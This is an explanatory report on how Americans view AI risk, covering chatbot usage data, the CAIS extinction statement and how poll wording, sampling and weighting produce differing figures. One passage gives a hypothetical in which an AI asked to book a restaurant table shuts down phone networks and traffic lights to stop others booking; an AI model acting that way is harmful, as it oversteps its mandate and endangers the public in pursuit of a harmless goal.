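# Should Chatbot Users Worry More About AI Risk Than AI Developers Do? How Public Attitudes Form and What They Are Worth

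## The question and the people it compares

An artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, replying to requests that a person types or speaks. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude are similar. AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from any kind of AI, ranging from lost jobs and fraud to a loss of human control over the machines.

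About half of American adults now use chatbots, but in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of adults predicted that AI would have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and only 16% predicted a positive one. Some of the people who build the most capable AI have signed a warning about human extinction from AI, and their companies have continued to build it.

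Whether chatbot users should worry more about AI than its developers do depends on who the two groups are, which harms they have in mind and what "more concerned" means. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether users should relax because developers know the technology far better, or be alarmed because even people whose fortunes depend on AI say that it is dangerous.

### How the question became public

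OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public anxiety about AI rose along with its popularity. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many people working in the field signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made news because of its signatories, who include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that the leaders of Meta did not sign. The Los Angeles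 Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Company heads have continued to issue warnings since, and by the autumn of 2026 some of them were calling for a slowdown.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The number of chatbot users depends on how much use counts. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and 49% said they ever use a chatbot. Of all adults, 24% use one daily, including 4% who use one almost constantly, and another quarter use one several times a week or less. ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as those aged 50 and over (57% against 28%).

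Most of this use is humdrum. The full version of the Pew report, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), gives the purposes both for the whole adult population and for users alone:

| Purpose | Share of all US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (people in paid work only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
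| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

Very little on this list would give a user direct experience of the dangers in the CAIS statement. Someone who uses ChatGPT to look up recipes and tidy emails learns whether it is useful and how often it makes mistakes, but learns almost nothing about what a much more capable system might do in ten years. The experience is more relevant to nearer-term problems such as bad medical advice or the loss of private information.

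The sixteen-point rise in chatbot use since August 2024, when Pew's figure was 33%, is not an exact measure of growth because Pew changed the question. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and only asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would answer yes to the older question but could honestly answer no to the newer one. The newer wording is therefore stricter on that point, and it probably does not explain the rise.

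ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (December 2026). The figure comes from OpenAI and counts people active in a given week. That is a stricter measure than Pew's, which counts people who have ever used it, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Developers, experts and everyone else

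A developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, or a person who works on those models at such a company. OpenAI is a developer, and so is an engineer who works on its models.

"AI expert" is a looser label. Survey researchers choose experts who publish on AI or work with it, and most of the people they reach do not work for the leading developers. A professor who has studied computer vision for twenty years counts as an expert, though she may know no more than a newspaper reader about the systems OpenAI is running. CAIS also used categories that don't separate developers from other people when it sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Amodei among the scientists and Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT, among the notable figures, along with a congressman and a law professor. We can therefore learn little about developers' views from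 a survey of AI experts, or about their engineers' views from a statement by three chief executives.

Chatbot users, AI experts and developers are all members of the public. Nearly all AI experts use chatbots, and a developer who did not would be unusual. The question therefore compares people who only use AI with people who also make it. Unlike other users, developers know about systems the public has not seen, earn their living from AI, and decide what gets built.

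About half of American adults fall outside the comparison because they use no chatbot, but AI can still harm them. A driver can lose his job to a self-driving truck without ever having opened ChatGPT. Some non-users also use AI in other forms, since 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. So most of the dangers to users apply to the public at large. Users differ in that they get some benefit from the tools and worry did not keep them away. Gottfried and colleagues found that 54% of non-users gave concern about their personal information as a major reason for not using chatbots, and 45% gave distrust of the answers' accuracy.

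### Harm now and harm later

Some harms from AI are already here, such as criminals using it to copy a person's voice and cheat people who trust that voice. Long-run risk is harm that people expect from more capable future systems, including a loss of human control and the death of all humans. In one story used to illustrate this risk, an AI is asked to get a table at a popular restaurant, and it shuts down the phone networks and the traffic lights to keep other diners from booking first. The AI has no ill will toward anyone, but it pursues a harmless goal by means that no sane person would accept.

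Both examples come from an essay that a member of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston published in The Conversation in 2023, after the CAIS statement. The writer took voice fraud seriously but thought the fear of catastrophe overblown. That view rested partly on a claim that is now weaker, that existing AI carried out specific tasks, could not form and pursue plans, and lacked access to the systems through which it might do damage. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called "dots", which, Mediasat reports, act without waiting for a request. They sign in to websites with the user's permission and can pay for purchases that the user confirms. These abilities fall far short of switching off traffic lights, but the products on sale are no longer limited to doing what one asks, one task at a time. The writer also objected, on grounds that do not depend on the state of the technology,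 that talk of doomsday can hide slower losses, such as the weakening of people's own judgement as they hand more decisions to machines.

The public distinguishes near harms from distant ones. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A fair comparison of users with developers therefore has to specify which harm it is about. A user might dread a fake phone call from her son, while a developer who signed the CAIS statement gives fraud little thought. They have different events in mind, so neither is simply "more concerned" than the other.

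### Three meanings of "more concerned"

Even with the harm fixed, the claim that users should be more concerned than developers can mean three different things.

It may mean that users should think the harm is more **likely** than developers do. That is a matter of evidence and judgement. Anyone who defends it has to show that developers underrate the danger, perhaps because they want their work to turn out well, and that people outside the companies are in a position to correct them.

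The claim that users should worry more than developers may be about **stakes**, meaning that users have more to lose relative to what they gain. This claim can hold even if both groups agree exactly on the probability of harm, because it depends on who suffers if things go wrong and who profits if they go right.

Or it may be a claim about **action**, that users should do more about the risk by voting, complaining, joining a campaign, or changing which products they buy. How much a person should do depends on what they can achieve as well as on how bad the danger is. Someone who runs an AI company can achieve more by delaying a product than a subscriber can by cancelling a $20 plan.

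The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. His chief worry about AI is job losses, including his own, and he can picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. But he said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Now imagine a driver in his position who uses a chatbot, and an engineer at an AI company. Suppose both put the chance that driverless trucks take over long-haul freight within ten years at 30%. If it happens, the driver loses a wage of, say, $60,000 a year, so his expected loss is 0.3 × $60,000, or $18,000 a year. The chatbot saves him some paperwork, worth perhaps $1,000. The engineer loses nothing in that event, and her shares may well go up. The driver can say without contradiction that he has more to lose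 than she has, that her estimate of the probability is as good as his, and that there is nothing useful for him to do. He accepts the claim about stakes and rejects the other two. (The figures are invented, and the point survives any others that leave him with the larger net loss.)

The same distinctions affect how to read the CAIS statement, which gives no probability of extinction. Someone who put the chance at one in two could sign it, and so could someone who put it at one in a hundred and found that intolerable. The signatories agreed that the world as a whole should make reducing the risk a priority, so the statement does not show that developers consider extinction likely.

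Pollsters ask about all three as well, and the answers differ. When ABC and its partners asked about likelihood, a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction. The question closest to stakes was how AI affects people personally, and 49% called it bad for them and 50% good, although 57% called it bad for society. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many Americans seem to want protection from a danger without thinking the worst outcome likely. The gap between a third and eight in ten is wide, but it is only a rough indication of this, because the figures come from different questions in different surveys, and a government can lose control of a technology in ways that fall well short of extinction.

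## How surveys measure concern about AI, and why their answers differ

In October 2026, a third of Americans told one pollster that AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Ten months earlier, 77% had told another that they were concerned AI could threaten humanity. Seen alone, the first figure would suggest a fairly calm public and the second a public close to panic. Most of the gap comes from differences in the questions, though some could come from the people each company reached, chance, or changes in opinion between the two polls.

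### Who answers

Pollsters typically interview one or two thousand adults to estimate what all adults in the United States think. These estimates are easiest to trust when they come from a probability sample, in which the pollster knows each adult's chance of being included. Ipsos, which ran the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, maintains a standing panel of this type called the KnowledgePanel. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a survey of 2,021 adults on the same panel, reports that members are recruited through address-based sampling. Ipsos picks home addresses at random and invites the people who live there, and people cannot volunteer to join.

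An opt-in sample is drawn from people who signed up to answer surveys. YouGov, the source of the 77%, used such a panel when it questioned 1,287 adults online on 4 December 2025. The chance that any given adult was on the panel is unknown. This weakness is tolerable for most subjects but more serious for AI, because people who answer online surveys in their spare time may be more at ease with technology than their neighbours, and people who never go online are left out. Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Pew includes people without internet access. Until June 2024 Pew gave tablets and data plans to panel members who had no internet at home, and it now interviews some people by telephone.

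A rough comparison suggests that YouGov's respondents were not unusually keen on AI. In December 2025, 35% of them said they used AI tools at least once a week. Two months later, 34% of Pew's probability sample said they used a chatbot several times a week or more. The questions differ, so the similar results are only weak evidence, but a panel full of enthusiasts would probably have reported much higher use. Probability samples can also be unrepresentative, because most people ignore the invitation and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

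### Weighting and the margin of error

After collecting the answers, the pollster weights them. If people under 30 make up a fifth of all adults but only a tenth of those who replied, the pollster counts each of them twice and each older person slightly less than once. This matters in polls about AI because age groups disagree. ABC News reported that in the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Without weighting, a sample with too few young people would slightly understate how many adults hold that view.

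Weighting can only correct for traits that the pollster has measured and can compare with a trusted count of the population. YouGov weighted by age, race, gender, education and region. In its September 2026 poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), it also weighted by how people voted in 2024. No census counts the people who like computers or distrust big companies, so if a panel has too many of either, weighting by age and education may not correct the imbalance.

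Weighting also makes a survey less precise, because some people's answers then count more than others'. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports this loss as a "design effect" of 1.68 on a sample of 1,330 adults. Dividing 1,330 by 1.68 gives about 790, so the weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. Its margin of error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random sample of 1,330.

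The margin of error measures how far a poll may stray from the truth by the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gave a certain answer, the usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. In the October poll, 57% of 2,545 adults said AI was bad for society, so p × (1 − p) is 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.2451. Dividing by 2,545 gives 0.0000963, the square root of that is 0.0098, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. ABC News gives the margin as 2 points. If Ipsos had run the same poll a hundred times that week, about 95 of the results would have fallen within two points of the figure it would get by asking everyone it could in principle reach.

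In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, which had a margin of error of 1.6 points, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society. That is 17 points fewer than the share who called AI bad in the October poll, which had a margin of 2 points. Chance alone might produce a gap of about 2.6 points between the two polls (combining their margins as √(2² + 1.6²)), and the actual gap is more than six times that size.

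Chance explains even less of the gap on extinction. ABC News puts the margin of error at 2.8 points for questions that only half the sample answered. Even if we use that larger figure for the extinction question and treat YouGov's 1,287 respondents as a random sample (margin 2.7), chance could account for only about 4 points of the 44-point gap. These margins also don't cover errors from a biased panel or a leading question. In its notes to an April 2026 poll in the same series, Ipsos (2026) warned that sampling error "is not the only cause of differences in polls".

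When pollsters ask nearly the same question, however, they get nearly the same answer. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said that AI was advancing "too quickly". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that in October, 64% of a different sample told the AP-NORC poll that it was developing "too fast".

### The questionnaire

Pew's survey is a useful example because Pew publishes its questionnaire along with the instructions to its programmers. Pew asked people what effect AI would have on society over the next two decades. They could answer very positive, somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat negative, very negative or not sure.

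People tend to favour answers near the top of a list they read and near the end of a list they hear. To cancel this out, Pew Research Center reversed the list for some respondents, so they saw "very negative" first. "Not sure" always came last. On screen, it appeared below a blank line so that people could find it without being steered to it. Telephone interviewers asked separately, "Or are you not sure?"

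The order of the questions also matters. Pew asked about AI's impact on society before it brought up the pace of development or the safety of personal information. If a pollster first asked people about hacking, fraud and lost jobs, those harms would be on their minds when they were asked whether AI was good or bad. A Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) includes a note that wording and order can influence results.

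Answers may also depend on what respondents take "AI" to mean. Before 2026, Pew opened its survey with a short definition of AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2026 it dropped the definition and instead asked people what type of AI came to mind first. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%) and images and videos (7%). Fewer than one in 200 named AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks by themselves and that worry many researchers most. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is bad for society may well be thinking of ChatGPT or a fake video on Facebook.

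### Good or bad for society

Four recent polls asked Americans for their overall opinion of AI. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. Pew asked its question two months later. In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about AI's impact on society, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll came three weeks later.

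| Source and date of poll | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, December 2025 | AI programs like ChatGPT, for America | 40% | 41% | 20% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos), September 2026 | AI's impact on society at present | 39% | 11% | 50% |
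| ABC News (ABC/Post/Ipsos), October 2026 | AI, for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

The most telling comparison is between the last two rows, which show polls that Ipsos carried out three weeks apart. The negative share rose from 39% to 57%, but the positive share nearly quadrupled, when it would have fallen if opinion had soured. Public opinion also very rarely moves that fast. Half the respondents took neither side in the Reuters version, while almost everybody chose one in the ABC version.

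The ABC question offered degrees of good and bad. ABC News reported that 17% called AI "extremely" bad and 2% "extremely" good, and the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, put the share who called it very or extremely harmful at about a third. That leaves roughly 24% who called it bad to a milder degree. They belong in the 57%, but many of them might have chosen a middle answer if they had seen one.

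ABC's October poll made people choose between "good" and "bad", whereas 44% of Pew's respondents were in the middle. If everyone who took a side in the Pew survey would have given the same answer in October, the middle group must have added 17 points to "bad" and 26 to "good", a split of about three to two for "good". Each poll also asked how AI affects people personally. Pew found 23% positive, 31% negative and 46% in between or unsure, and matching ABC's near-even split again requires the middle group to favor "good" by about three to two. These calculations compare separate samples, taken eight months apart and asked about different time frames. Still, they show that the poll with the larger negative share isn't necessarily the more pessimistic one. ABC's poll had the larger share answering "bad", but "bad" led "good" by 15 points there and by 24 in Pew's.

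A middle option does not explain all of the differences, because Napolitan's poll offered one and still came out even. Its question named a product that many people use and like, and it asked about America, which may have brought economic rivalry to mind. The poll also surveyed voters and was the earliest of the four. In July 2025 the same pollster had asked the same question and found 48% good and 28% bad. A shift of that size between two polls with identical wording is much better evidence that people changed their minds than any comparison between rows of the table.

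### Extinction, risk and threat

Questions about the end of humanity vary even more. Besides the ABC and YouGov polls, three others from 2026 asked such questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the beginning of June. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a September poll of 2,064 adults for Politico. Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

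| Source and date of poll | The answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | Significant risk of AI destroying humanity, or almost certain to | 37% |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | The same, with "moderate risk" added | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
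| YouGov, December 2025 | Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | 77% |

Differences in wording can explain why ABC's figure is so much lower. A change in opinion since December can't, because Quinnipiac published its 73% nine days before interviewing began for the ABC poll. ABC's 33% counts only respondents who rated the risk of extinction as high. *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes the answer as "high or very high", so the figure probably combines two ratings. YouGov's 77% includes anyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI *could* be a threat to humanity, and such a threat might fall far short of killing everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could reasonably tell Ipsos that the risk isn't high and tell YouGov that she is concerned, just as most people would be concerned about a 3% chance of their house burning down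 this year.

YouGov's total combines the 39% who were "very concerned" with the 38% who were concerned to a lesser degree. The 39% alone is much closer to ABC's third. A single question in the Politico poll can produce a similar gap. Of its respondents, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share who are alarmed can correctly be reported as 37%, which is near the ABC figure, or as 63% if those who saw a moderate risk are included. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported the 63% figure.

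### Agreeing with a statement

Some polls read out a statement and ask whether people agree. But some respondents will agree with nearly anything, out of politeness or haste, or because they have no view and agreeing takes less effort than objecting. This tendency, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias, inflates the measured support for whatever the statement claims.

Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, used this format in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 19% disagreed. The next statement was that AI would expose young people to harmful content online. Because both statements described harms, someone who tends to agree with any statement would have been counted as a pessimist on both.

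In a widely reported Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Gorge News Center's *Poll shows 61% of Americans say AI is a threat to civilization* (2023) adds that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. It also mentions people who "strongly agree", which suggests that the poll asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 respondents would have agreed with either that statement or its opposite. Then only 51 of the 61 held the view. If Ipsos had instead asked whether AI was *no* threat to civilisation, those 10 would have joined the 22 who saw no threat, making 32. The worried would have led by 19 points instead of 39, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A careful pollster puts the statement to half the sample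 and its opposite to the other half, then compares the results.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has run several surveys on AI risk, asked American adults about the CAIS statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and 59% agreed with it. Agreement bias may have raised that figure somewhat. Agreeing with the statement also means accepting that AI could cause extinction, that the world should act on it, and that the problem belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed for their reasons, the most common was that other problems, climate change in particular, deserved priority, and the second was that AI could not cause extinction. So some people who disagreed may take the danger seriously but rank it below another problem.

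### Asking for a number

Words such as "high" and "likely" mean different things to different people, so asking for a percentage seems sensible. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to choose a phrase, and estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Two months later, it asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, as Rethink Priorities noted in a later study of British opinion, but the median was around 15% and the mean was 26%.

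The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, so half of American adults gave 15% or more. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a minority who answer 80% or 100% can raise it considerably. Saying that "Americans put the risk at 26%" would therefore misdescribe nearly all of them, especially those in the largest cluster of answers.

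Many high answers may not be estimates, because people who have no idea how likely something is often write 50% to mean they don't know. Suppose that 70 of 100 respondents consider extinction very unlikely and write 1%, while the other 30 have no view and write 50%. The mean is (70 × 1 + 30 × 50) ÷ 100, or 15.7%, although nobody in the group believes the risk is close to that. The median is 1%. In a real survey, with answers spread over the whole range, the people with no view would raise the median too, though by less than the mean. Pollsters can reduce this distortion by offering a separate "don't know" option, or by asking those who write 50% whether they mean an even chance.

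The scale also fails to separate very small probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand will write 0 or 1, and so will someone who thinks it is one in a hundred. The difference would be trivial for most purposes, but for an event that would kill eight billion people, the second estimate implies a hundred times as many expected deaths as the first.

Answers in percentages also don't correspond neatly to answers in words. Half the public gave a chance of 15% or more by 2100, but only 22% chose "moderately likely" or above for the next fifty years. The longer period explains part of the gap. Many people may also think a 15% chance is too low to call "likely", even though it would be an appalling risk to everyone's lives.

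### Worry in daily life

People can believe in a danger and seldom think about it. Many want strict rules for nuclear power stations, for example, but don't worry about them day to day. In the April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in daily life about bad effects from AI, and 72% said little or not at all. Two months later, 59% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since the two shares add up to 131%, at least three in ten adults must have held both positions, unless opinion moved sharply in between.

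Questions that make people choose between problems give still lower figures. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely put at least two other issues ahead of AI. The poll's title says they "don't care", which goes too far. Someone who can't pay the rent may name prices and housing and still care a great deal about AI. Or they may have said "likely" without much conviction. Answers to this type of question don't show which is true.

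Rankings also depend on what else is on the list. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to select up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. A respondent who considered AI the fourth most likely cause could not say so, however worried they were. Rethink Priorities' British study likewise found much less concern about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. Such results show how concern about AI compares with concern about other risks, so AI's rank could stay the same even if people became more worried about all of them.

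### What each type of question can show

A question that forces a choice between good and bad shows which way people lean when they have to choose. That helps predict a vote on a new data centre, where voters can't answer "a bit of both", but it reveals little about how firmly they hold the view. A scale with a middle option and a "not sure" shows how many people have made up their minds. However, the middle answer is ambiguous, because "equally positive and negative" could come from someone who expects AI to cure cancer and wreck democracy, or from someone who expects it to make very little difference.

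Questions about concern are good at identifying people who would dismiss a danger altogether. In YouGov's poll, 17% were not very or not at all concerned. But these questions don't measure how probable the other 77% think the danger is. Questions that grade risk in words are better for comparing dangers within the same poll, because each respondent presumably uses "high" in much the same sense throughout. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 40 points more than saw a high risk of extinction, and that difference is more reliable than either figure alone.

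To test whether users think harm is more likely than developers do, researchers need to ask both groups for the percentage chance of the same event over the same period, offer a separate "don't know" option, and report medians. Surveys of AI experts have asked for such percentages, but few of those experts are developers. To measure stakes, researchers need to ask people what they themselves stand to gain and lose. To measure support for action, they need to name a policy and preferably what people would have to give up for it, since almost anyone will support safety when they give up nothing.

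The CAIS statement allows a better comparison than most survey items, because developers and a sample of the public have responded to the same sentence. But the developers chose to sign it publicly, while the public answered a pollster privately. Comparing the public's 59% with a share of developers would require polling a representative sample of developers on the sentence, including those who declined to sign.

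## What the public has said since 2021

The longest record of changes in American opinion comes from a question that Pew Research Center has repeated word for word since 2021. Pew asks adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The age groups below come from Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), and the last column gives Pew's figures for the share of adults who use ChatGPT.

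| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 44% |

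Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Concern grew by 13 to 16 points in every age group, so no single generation can account for it. In the same period, ChatGPT became famous and the first widely reported warnings about extinction appeared. Annual surveys are too infrequent to separate the effects of the two.

The total barely moved after 2023. Pew Research Center interviewed 3,488 people in June 2026, and two polls of that size can differ by two points by chance. Meanwhile, the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled. Pew reworded its ChatGPT question in 2026, but the share had already nearly doubled by 2025.

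Using ChatGPT could affect people's concern without visibly changing the national figure. The share of adults who use it grew by 26 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. If starting to use it made a person 10 points less likely to be concerned, the national figure would fall by only 2.6 points, and a small rise in concern among everyone else would hide that drop.

Although the total has stayed steady, concern has also changed a lot within age groups. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 19% to 11%. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Ageing would account for only about two points of that twelve-point fall, since about a fifth of the people in that bracket in 2026 were 47 to 49 in 2023 and came from a less worried group. In 2023 the youngest adults were 19 points less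 concerned than the oldest, and by 2026 the gap was 4 points.

### Expecting harm in one's own life

Quinnipiac University asks American adults whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm. When Quinnipiac University repeated the question in March 2026, 55% did. Several other questions also appeared in both polls:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
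|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% |
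| Can trust information from AI most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |

The margins of error, 2.5 points in 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, are too small to explain an 11-point rise. Over the same period, the share with no opinion on the day-to-day question fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell by 4, from 38% to 34%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion for the first time rather than from optimists changing their minds, but we can't tell which people changed their answers because the surveys used separate samples.

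Over almost the same twelve months, Pew's figure rose by only 2 points. The two polls may measure different changes. Pew asks whether people feel more concern or more excitement about AI. A woman who was a little uneasy about AI in 2025 and dreads losing her job to it in 2026 would answer "more concerned" both times. Her answer to Quinnipiac might well change, because she now expects AI to damage her own life.

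Quinnipiac's employment figures fit that explanation. After the jump of 2023, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs, like Pew's measure, hardly changed between May 2023 and April 2025. It then rose by 9 points in under a year.

The difference could also come from who happened to answer, since Quinnipiac telephones a fresh sample each time and there are only two polls to compare. An unusually gloomy sample in March 2026 would have raised many of these figures together. But a gloomier sample would probably also have trusted AI's answers less, and that figure hardly changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, also suggests that the change Quinnipiac found is real. Most likely, Americans' general attitude to AI settled in 2023, and since 2025 more of them have come to expect harm to themselves.

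Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which both offered a middle answer, only 9% of respondents in each chose the positive one. The Napolitan poll of December 2025 is therefore unusual in finding voters evenly split over programs like ChatGPT.

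### What people fear most

Many Americans worry about long-run risk from AI, but they worry more about harms that are nearer or that other people would cause. In the October 2026 ABC poll, twice as many people saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction, and even more saw a high risk of hacking. CBS News found in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that more worry about people using the models to harm others. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 73% were concerned about human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said that Americans were much more worried about people misusing AI.

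Privacy is near the top of the public's concerns about AI. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported in April 2026, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Fewer said it hurts job creation (56%, against 21% who said it helps) or the national economy (42% against 27%). In Pew Research Center's February survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure.

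People also worry that they, and especially the young, will become dependent on AI. In April 2025, 83% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned AI would weaken the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves, including 54% who were very concerned. The Los Angeles Times quotes Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments but is deeply worried about its effect on children.

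Public concern about fraud is harder to rank because the closest poll questions are about hacking and deception. Concern about both is high. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 86% were concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information, slightly more than were concerned about AI's effect on children's thinking.

Much of the fear about jobs is about other people's jobs. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own. White-collar workers (71%) and blue-collar workers (73%) were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs. Some of these people must be too pessimistic about the country or too confident about themselves, unless the losses fall heavily on a minority. Concern about one's own job is a better guide to a user's personal stake in AI than expectations about jobs in general.

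Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is one of the few polls that compare fear of AI with fears unrelated to technology. Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026) reports the results of the April 2026 edition, for which NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 1,221 adults online. Of these, 61.1% were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials, 58% of a new world war, 51.9% of AI harming politics, 51.8% of a loved one falling seriously ill and 49.7% of AI harming the economy. The two AI fears ranked third and seventh, but the difference between their percentages is smaller than the margin of error. AI's first appearance in the top ten also doesn't show that fear has grown, because Chapman had not asked specifically about AI before.

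### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but few want it to stop. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. CBS News found very little support for halting AI. Most of its respondents expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

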